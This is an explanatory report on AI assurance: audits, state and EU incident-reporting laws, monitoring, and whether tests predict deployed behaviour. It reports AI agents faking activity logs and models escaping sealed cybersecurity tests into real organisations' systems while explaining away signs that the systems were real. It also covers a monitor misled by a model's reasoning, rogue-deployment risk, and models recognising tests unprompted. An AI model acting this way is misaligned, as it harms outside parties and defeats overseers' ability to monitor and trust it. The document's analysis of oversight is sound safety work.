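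Apollo proposes testing intermediate versions of a model, inspecting the training data and rewards, and reviewing the developer's record of what went wrong and how it responded. This record matters because each fix may be reasonable on its own, but dozens together could train the model to hide its reasoning. Apollo suggests that developers start by running an outsider's tests on the intermediate versions themselves. They could later share small portions of data, or data from old training runs, which competitors would value less.

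Apollo says it is "very uncertain" about its central claim, that scheming is substantially easier to detect during training. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet seen this kind of schemer emerge outside experiments, so it isn't clear how to test for one even with perfect access. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit from demand for them. But the case for keeping the records is strong even if Apollo is wrong about scheming, because an auditor can't reconstruct a decision that nobody wrote down.

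### An assessment of four companies

In early 2026, METR tried assessing companies instead of individual models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The report assesses whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

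Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR added its own tests and public evidence, and sorted the facts into means (the harmful actions that agents could carry out), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would let them succeed). METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four.

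METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them.

A test tied to a product launch would have missed some of this risk, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies release, and tentatively planned another for late 2026. But the report avoids inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell which one most needs to improve. METR also says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability, since any company could have withdrawn without explanation.

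### The level reached by December 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level of current practice and counted an earlier METR review of Anthropic's work on sabotage risk among the first examples. Most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators repeat the assessment.

Practice then moved some way towards AAL-2. The Frontier Risk Report covered internal models and company-wide monitoring, which goes beyond an AAL-1 audit of one system. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for outside evaluators to work inside their companies.

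These evaluators may have the access that AAL-2 requires, and Brundage and colleagues suggest embedded auditors as one route to continuous monitoring at higher levels. But an AAL-2 audit also has to repeat some of the company's tests, compare its policies with its decisions, confirm which model customers use and publish a conclusion at a stated level of confidence. The METR pilot lasted a month and depended partly on information that the companies chose to supply. On balance, a few leading companies appear to have reached AAL-1 by December 2026, with parts of AAL-2 in place, while AAL-3 remains a plan. Brundage and colleagues estimated that AAL-2 would become feasible in early to mid-2026, which may have been right, but companies have been slower to adopt the whole level.

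### An assurance process for ordinary systems

None of this is designed for the bank, which uses a model that another company may have built. Brundage and colleagues leave such organisations out, though they argue that an audit of a product can't be fully credible unless someone has also audited the underlying model. Kim and colleagues' assurance process suits the loan assistant better.

They began with five requirements based on gaps they found in existing methods. An assurance process should examine how people built a system and what it does. It should cover every stage of the system's life and everyone involved, including the people it affects. It should give assessors clear instructions and lead to specific recommendations, and there should be evidence that it is usable and effective.

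Their prototype has four parts, and at the bank an assessor might use them as follows:

- A responsibility matrix lists who should do what at each stage. It might show that nobody is responsible for adjusting the number of reviewers when the queue grows.
- A set of interview questions covers everyone from managers to applicants. Reviewers could describe their 58 seconds per case, and applicants could explain why they gave up when the assistant asked for more documents.
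- A maturity matrix compares the bank's work and its results with good practice at each stage, using documents, data and test results as well as the interviews.
- A report template turns the findings into recommendations, such as hiring reviewers or sending abandoned applications to them.

The researchers tried the prototype on two real systems. One tags business documents at a large private company, and the other helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the process is usable in both settings and can find problems specific to each system. They also learned from the trials that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

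This is a promising start, but the people who designed the process also ran both trials, and the experts judged how useful it seemed without applying it to a system of their own. Kim and colleagues say that large, long-term studies are still needed. They also don't claim to show that a better development process causes better results, so a high process score is no substitute for counting wrongful refusals.

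They also define "third party" loosely, as someone outside the team that designs, builds and runs the system, which could include an auditor from another department of the bank. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to give credible assurance by itself. An internal auditor might find the 58 seconds just as easily, but a refused applicant would have less reason to believe a favourable report from one.

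### What Illinois and the White House require

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The law requires an independent audit every year, which California's and New York's frontier AI laws do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement applies to large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit requirement starts a year later. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on the publication of reports.

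NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditor has to check whether a company follows its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. These risks include mass casualties from AI-assisted weapons and harm from a model that escapes its developer's control. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models. The audit could therefore include unreleased models, which an examination of public products would miss.

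In CDEI's terms this is compliance assurance, with the company writing much of the standard. If a framework promises one test a year of whether the company's models can help with biological weapons, an auditor could confirm that the company ran it, even if the company releases a new model every month. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors compare the company with industry best practice, partly because a company that promises little leaves auditors little to check. An Illinois audit could still be useful where the framework makes specific promises, and outsiders can criticise the published text.

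The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so a company may hire auditors whose skills don't suit the standards.

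### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. For a company at the Illinois threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so price is a weak objection to AAL-2 for the largest developers. It is a much stronger one for a small company, which is one reason to match the level of the audit to the risk.

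The delay from an audit may cost a developer more than the auditor's fee. If an audit needs the finished model, every week of testing can postpone the release by a week, and a competitor that skips the audit gains that time. Requiring audits of all leading companies would remove most of this disadvantage. Apollo also points out that outsiders can examine training while it is under way, without delaying the release.

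Leaks are a more serious problem, because each person with access could reveal the company's secrets. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable mainly in bulk from information that fits into a few sentences. Training data are mostly valuable in bulk, so a company can have auditors analyse them on its own machines and limit how much they can copy. A better training method might take one sentence to explain, so an auditor could remember it without copying anything. To protect that kind of information, the company has to rely on confidentiality agreements and choosing trustworthy people. It could also divide the work so that no auditor sees everything.

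Auditors also have secrets, such as the questions in their private tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an audit must therefore protect both sides. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss safeguards that would let evaluators work remotely and look inside a model while protecting the evaluators and the developer's data. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that hides each side's material from the other, but Brundage and colleagues report that these trials used only small models that were not in commercial use. For now, a company that wants a deep audit of its best model will probably have to let the auditors work on its own premises or equipment.

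The shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argues that the law requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares the future auditors to financial accounting firms. Accountants can draw on established standards, but assessing AI systems is an open technical and policy challenge, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). An experienced auditor can check whether a company ran a test without knowing whether the test measures anything useful.

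Brundage and colleagues propose that several teams share an audit. An accounting firm could examine records and decisions, a specialist group could test the models, and a security firm could try to steal the weights. One lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit, so that no problem is missed because each team assumed another would examine it. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academic researchers and accrediting auditors. They warn that auditors may refuse the riskiest systems if a lawsuit could cost them far more than they earn, and recommend limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

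Training people will take time, and Apollo adds that auditors need access to gain experience, but developers are reluctant to grant access to inexperienced auditors. Small pilots can help, as METR's did. Laws could make the shortage worse if demand for audits grows faster than the number of people who can do them well. Brundage and colleagues therefore want regular public measurements of how many audits the field can carry out and how good they are. Legislators could use these to decide how quickly to extend audit requirements to more companies or raise the level they require.

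## Monitoring and incident reporting: oversight from systems in use

Even a deep audit describes a system only as it was when the auditors examined it, so advocates of monitoring argue that assurance should rest mainly on what a system does in operation. Cybersecurity teams used to rely on periodic checklists, but threats and networks changed too quickly, so they began checking continuously whether their controls worked. Lupo and colleagues expect AI to need the same shift, partly because there are too few auditors to review every AI agent separately.

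Using a system also provides evidence that assessments before deployment cannot. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The absence of incidents is useful evidence only if someone is able to notice them when they happen.

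### From a log entry to a repair

Monitoring starts with a log. For each loan application, the bank needs to record the documents, the assistant's version and settings, the tools it used, its recommendation, and what the reviewer opened and decided. Later the bank can add whether the applicant appealed or repaid. If the log leaves out the version and settings, staff who find a bad decision can't work out who else the same fault affected.

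Separate software should write the activity log and store it where the AI system cannot alter it. In summer 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test faked parts of their activity logs, according to a METR investigation described by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Staff can read only a sample of cases, so software checks the overall figures for drift, a gradual or sudden change in the inputs or the system's behaviour. According to Alsayed, monitoring platforms often track a model's confidence, response times, changes in incoming data and differences in performance between groups.

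Suppose the assistant handles 2,000 applications a day at one bank and normally recommends refusing half. The daily refusal rate would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. If the bank set an alarm for any day when the rate was more than 3.4 points from 50%, chance would cause a false alarm about once a year. If a new version cut the rate to 45%, the alarm would very probably go off on the first day.

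Suppose the assistant starts misreading weekly payslips and refuses all 40 of the day's weekly-paid applicants instead of 20. The overall refusal rate rises by only one percentage point, which is too little to trigger an alarm. The refusal rate among those 40 people has doubled, so a separate alarm for their group would go off at once. However, separate alarms for each group would also produce more false alarms. With 50 groups and equally sensitive alarms, the bank would get a false alarm about once a week.

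Some drift doesn't show up in the applications or the recommendations. If living costs rise sharply, an income that was enough to support a loan last year may no longer be enough, even though the applications look the same and the assistant makes the same recommendations. The bank finds out months later, when borrowers miss payments.

Alarms also have to reach someone who can act on them. The bank could decide in advance that they go to the engineer on duty, who has an hour to explain each one. An engineer who can't explain an alarm may switch the assistant off without asking the manager whose lending targets would suffer, and staff then decide the cases by hand. The supplier, which also serves other banks, may withdraw a version from all of them.

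The bank should also control who can dismiss an alarm. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers at the company dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left the environments in use for longer. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

After a real failure, engineers repair the fault and add it to the tests that run before each release. They also search the old logs for other people it affected, and check why the hazard analysis missed it. Anthropic follows a similar process for misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company reports using what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Readers can't determine from this account how many operations went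 unnoticed.

### One failure in ten days

Suppose the loan assistant is now used by 50 banks and handles 100,000 cases a day. In one case in 10,000, or ten cases a day, it makes a much worse mistake than an ordinary wrong refusal. It confuses two people with similar names and decides one person's application based on the other's debts.

Staff at the supplier read a random 1% of cases, or 1,000 a day. Even if they recognise every one of these failures they read, they will find one every ten days on average. By then the assistant will have mixed up about 100 people. There is a 37% chance that staff will find none in ten days. If they recognise only half of the mix-ups they read, the average wait doubles to 20 days.

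A bank working alone would find far fewer mix-ups. With 2,000 cases a day, it would have one every five days, and if it read 1% of its cases, it would find one about every 500 days. Pooling the logs, or at least the reports of failures, lets the supplier find a pattern that would look like an isolated mistake at any one bank.

Targeted sampling can find more failures without any extra reading. Suppose software can flag applicants who share a name with someone else in the credit records. It flags 500 cases a day, including six of the ten mix-ups. Staff read all 500, plus a random 500 of the remaining 99,500. They now see about six failures a day instead of one every ten days.

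The other four mix-ups a day involve misspelled names, which the software doesn't flag. Staff will see one of those about every 50 days. Unanticipated failures also become harder to find, because the random sample is half its former size. A supplier that stopped random reading would search only for problems it already knew about. It would also lose its estimate of the overall failure rate, because six mix-ups in 500 flagged cases is 1.2%, 120 times the true rate.

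### Which changes should void an earlier conclusion

Monitoring can find failures and show that an old assurance conclusion no longer applies. The second use depends on knowing the conditions under which the conclusion is valid. For example, if an assessor finds that reviewers catch 90% of wrong refusals, that finding holds for the version of the assistant, the screen and the kind of applicant in the assessment. If the assessor lists these conditions beside the finding, the bank knows what to monitor.

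| Change | At the bank | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces version 4.2 with 4.3 | The measured error rate, and the reviewers' catch rate, since new errors may look different |
| New tool | The assistant can now close applications as well as recommend | The hazard analysis, which never considered that action |
| Altered filter | An engineer loosens the filter that keeps health information out of decisions | Tests of the filter, and any claim that relied on it |
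| New user group | The bank opens the service to self-employed people | Error rates measured on applicants with payslips |

Each change should void only the conclusions that depend on what changed. For example, opening the service to self-employed people doesn't cast doubt on the hold that stops unreviewed refusals, unless their applications arrive by a new route. If every small edit voided every conclusion, the bank would either stop improving the assistant or stop taking the conditions seriously.

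A condition also has to be specific enough for software or a person to check. If it says only "no significant change to the system", whoever wants the release decides what counts as significant. A condition such as "version 4.2, settings a91f, no tools beyond the four on this list" can be compared with the live system every night, and a mismatch can reopen a dynamic safety case, trigger a new assessment or lead the bank to restore the old version.

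New York's RAISE Act contains a loose legal parallel. Under the text on the New York State Senate website, a frontier developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company decides that a modification is substantial, so the company sets its own threshold, but outsiders can read it.

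Conditions about controls are easy to overlook because people assume that a control they have written down is in place. For example, a test of a dangerous ability requires a sealed test environment.

### A sealed test with an open connection

Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests in 2026. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but the test environment, built by the evaluation company Irregular, was connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, neither of which knew about the connection. An auditor who read the test's description would have found the right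 control, no internet access, even though it was not in place.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its old test records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day, it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. No alarm had revealed them. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

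In its first search, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while assembling records for an independent review that METR was preparing, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. The evidence had been in Anthropic's logs for about seven months.

Anthropic then ran a much wider search, an example of targeted sampling. Software scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This result is more reassuring than the first search's because it didn't depend on anyone guessing which tests had an internet connection. But the search still relied on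 Claude, Anthropic's own model, to judge the flagged records.

The explanation also changed. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models seemed to believe that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. After a closer study, it concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. Companies that publish quickly will sometimes get the cause wrong, so readers should trust an early incident report's account of events more than its explanation of them.

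Anthropic also tested which monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The models in the tests ran without the safeguards used in released products, which is normal when testers want to measure a model's full ability.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against cyberattacks in released products | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
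| Check on each action, from Anthropic's coding product | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 7% | Blocked 55% |
| Review of the records afterwards | Probably missed it, flagging about 1% of actions | Flagged it, but only because the model described the harm | Flagged about half of the actions in the attack |

The later review failed on Claude Mythos 5, the case that worried Anthropic most, because the monitor read the model's reasoning and accepted its claim that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. The privacy assessor made a similar mistake by relying on a description from Google's management. Evidence of what a system did should count for more than the system's own account of it.

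Before the incidents, Anthropic mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of test records after the tests had finished. It has since built a live monitor that checks for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but this is a fairly easy test because the monitor was built in response to them.

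Anthropic now also requires testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and asks them to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. It asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to these practices. Checking the connection before each test is the simplest of these changes and would probably have prevented all four incidents. Under its agreement to investigate, METR received access to staff and confidential information for an initial eight weeks.

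### What companies have to report

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish what happened. Incident-reporting laws are meant to make sure that governments also hear about serious failures from companies less willing to disclose them.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of high-risk systems |
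| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity and type |
| Immediate danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | Covered by the deadlines above |
| Starts to apply | January 2026 | January 2027 | Probably December 2027 for lending |

The Californian deadlines come from the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Reports under the law go to Cal OES, the state's emergency office, whose portal also accepts reports from the public. The law also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). A large developer that fails to report can be penalized up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later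 ones.

These laws cover only "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois all define the term in the same way, and that three of its four categories require actual harm:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
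- A catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

These laws therefore don't require anyone to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, as long as nobody gets hurt. Most near misses also fall outside the definition, although safety engineers in other fields study them closely because they reveal a weakness before it kills anyone.

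A Cal OES official told state legislators on 10 August that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" under California's SB 53, and Mission Local reports that the law didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. METR's finding that OpenAI's agents had faked log entries, which bears directly on the deception category, came out later that month. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that officials often can't tell whether an incident meets such conditions until they have the information a report should provide.

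They propose that the duty to report should depend on what the government could learn about risk from an event. A company would report an unexpected dangerous ability or a failed safeguard, even if nobody was harmed. It could send a short notice first and a full report once it had dealt with the problem. Cal OES defends a narrower scope, and told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't intended to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. An office with few technical staff could miss a serious report among hundreds of minor ones. But the present definition errs much further toward too little reporting, since a government would probably learn of an accident that killed 50 people without a company report. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in.

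Another gap is that California's reporting deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident. Even if the state's definition had covered Anthropic's January incident, the 15 days would have begun in August, when the company found it. A developer that rarely examines its logs will find few incidents and have to file few reports. New York's deadline starts slightly earlier, when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, but the law doesn't require developers to look for those facts. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit some information in anonymous, combined form, so that those with better monitoring aren't put at a disadvantage for finding more incidents.

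The public will see little of what companies report. California and New York both exempt the reports from public records laws. California will publish anonymised, combined information each year from January 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, and calls on the state to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

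None of the state laws would cover the loan assistant unless a frontier model caused one of those extreme harms. The European rules apply more to everyday uses. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider would probably have to report the assistant refusing applicants because of their ethnicity, but probably not a single refusal caused by a misread payslip.

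Deadlines for reporting incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act range from two to 15 days, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. The July 2026 postponement covers three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the postponed sections include the rules that classify a lending system as high-risk. Until those rules apply in December 2027, the duty to report covers few systems.

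### Harm that monitoring finds too late, or never

Critics of relying on monitoring object that it works only after people are exposed to the system. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to OpenAI's own testing. By then, the break-in had already affected a company that had no part in the test.

Live monitors that block actions and gradual releases each answer part of this objection. If the supplier first sends 1% of cases to a new version, a fault that affects one applicant in 100 will harm about ten people on the first day instead of 1,000. The same trial does little for rare faults. At 1,000 cases a day, a failure that happens once in 10,000 cases would take about ten days to appear, and staff would still have to recognise it. For irreversible harm, such as help with a biological weapon, waiting for the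 first case is unacceptable, so assurance has to rest mainly on tests and controls before release. Assurance should rely mainly on monitoring where failures are frequent enough to count and the people affected can get a remedy.

Slow harm, such as a companion chatbot gradually becoming more indulgent, may produce no single reply that a monitor would flag. Other harm goes unreported, because someone refused after the assistant confused them with another person may believe they didn't qualify. The absence of flags or reports is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. Even if staff read 1,000 random cases and find no failures, the true rate could still be about three in 1,000, or 300 people a day in a system that handles 100,000 cases daily. To find slow or unreported harm, the supplier has to follow a sample of users for months, including those who stop using the system, and ask what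 happened to them.

All this reading intrudes on privacy. Reviewing 1,000 loan files a day exposes applicants' salaries, debts and perhaps medical letters to people they never dealt with, and conversations with a chatbot can be even more intimate. Logging how long each reviewer spends on a case also means monitoring the reviewers. The usual privacy protections, however, weaken oversight. Removing names from the files would hide the mix-ups that staff are looking for. Deleting records after 30 days would limit what a thief could steal, but the same rule at Anthropic would have destroyed the evidence of the January incident long before August.

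A compromise is to keep full records briefly and a thinner record for years. Anthropic's wide search began with little more than web and network addresses. A log of outside connections could have been used to find the affected tests without keeping everything the model wrote. The supplier could keep the version, the settings and a coded reference to each credit record the assistant opened. If the supplier later discovered the mix-ups, it could trace the people affected and ask them for their documents again.

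## Do tests predict how a deployed system behaves?

A bank that wants to know how a new version of its assistant will treat next month's loan applicants has to rely on tests. Advocates of testing before release treat the results as evidence about the product customers will use, but advocates of monitoring and hazard analysis doubt this because the people, data and software around a live system differ from those in the test. Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports these doubts about conventional tests, but also suggests that tests built from real use can predict common failures fairly well.

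### Four kinds of evaluation

Evaluations range from a fixed set of questions to a trial in a working business.

| Evaluation | At the bank | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The assistant reads 2,000 stored payslips, and software compares its answers with the correct incomes | Accuracy on a fixed set of tasks |
| Red-teaming | Testers forge payslips and hide instructions in documents to get a bad loan approved | Whether determined people can make the system fail |
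| Study of human users | Reviewers decide 200 prepared cases, half of them with the assistant's help | How well people perform with the system |
| Field trial | Six branches, picked at random, use the assistant for three months while the others don't | What changes in real work |

Benchmarks are easy to repeat, which makes them useful for comparing versions. Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible, but not how often customers will encounter it, because the testers went looking for it. Anthropic gives a similar warning about failure rates from its own targeted searches. Such a failure is evidence about deployment only to the extent that a similar situation could plausibly arise there and the model would behave the same way outside the test.

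### The right risk in the right setting

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose the bank wants to know whether its assistant treats applicants fairly, and tests how accurately it reads payslips. The assistant could read every payslip correctly and still give too little weight to income from part-time work, so a high score would be little evidence of fairness. Ecological validity is how closely the test's setting resembles real use. A test on clean scans would lack it if most applicants send photographs of crumpled payslips.

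*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, meaning that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One example is a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. The review covers research published up to 2024, and companies' private tests may be better or worse.

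SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, uses real problems from open-source software projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes automated tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written contributions to three projects, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. METR cautions that this doesn't show a fundamental limit on the agents' ability, because the agents, unlike a human developer, could not revise their code after feedback. Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that project tests often check one specific change, so they may fail a different solution that works.

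### What people add

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or whatever the person would normally use at home. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and less often than people not assigned a model.

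The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. Users also failed to adopt some of the models' correct suggestions. Tests without real users didn't predict these problems. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with people's results, and language models simulating patients did better than real people. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also only imagining an illness, so someone with real chest pain might behave differently.

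Tests can exaggerate danger as well as usefulness. Scores on biology questions, for example, may overstate how much language models would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners who used language models answered over 17% of computer-based biology questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those who had only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that model the steps for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use language models as well as the internet (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

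The trial had too few successes to rule out a benefit. A combined analysis estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the result is poor evidence of what a beginner could do with models from late 2026.

Field trials come closest to real use, but the most serious harms may be too rare for them to measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an AI assistant, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that the clinicians with the assistant wrote better notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians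 and clinics, the researchers found no significant effect on treatment failure. They noted that detecting modest differences in hospitalisations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

### What 3,000 clean trials can show

Suppose a system passes *n* independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is:

```
(1 − p)^n  ≈  e^(−np)

This falls to 5% when np ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n
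```

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in *n* trials more than 95% of the time. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is one failure in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that would still allow 1,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need about three million clean trials.

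This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the graders notice every failure. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 100 situations, each worded in 30 ways. If the system tends to handle all the wordings of a situation the same way, the developer has closer to 100 independent trials, and the bound rises to 3%. If the graders recognise only half of the failures, the bound doubles.

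Leaving situations out of the test is worse. Suppose 2% of real users are self-employed and the test includes none of them. At a million uses a day, about 20,000 would be of a kind the test never covered. If the system fails in a tenth of those, it will fail 2,000 times a day, twice what the calculation seemed to allow. More trials of the same kind would lower the bound without revealing any of these failures.

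Some users also look for weaknesses. If a forged payslip gets someone a loan, they may use it again and tell others, so a failure that was rare in random trials can become common. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, partly because users' behaviour changes.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and judge whether each came from a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

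A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites research with mixed results. In one study, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being in a test changed how often it took covert actions. In another, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of models that anyone can download.

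Developers usually check whether a model recognises that it is being tested by searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often such remarks appear in safety tests and in real traffic. A high rate in the tests suggests that they are unrealistic, but the report acknowledges that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

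There is evidence that models can recognise a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When the institute asked after each interaction whether it had been a test, the detection rate was 12.5% for Opus 4.5 and 45.5% for Opus 4.6. But the rate of unprompted remarks about tests fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who counted only those remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

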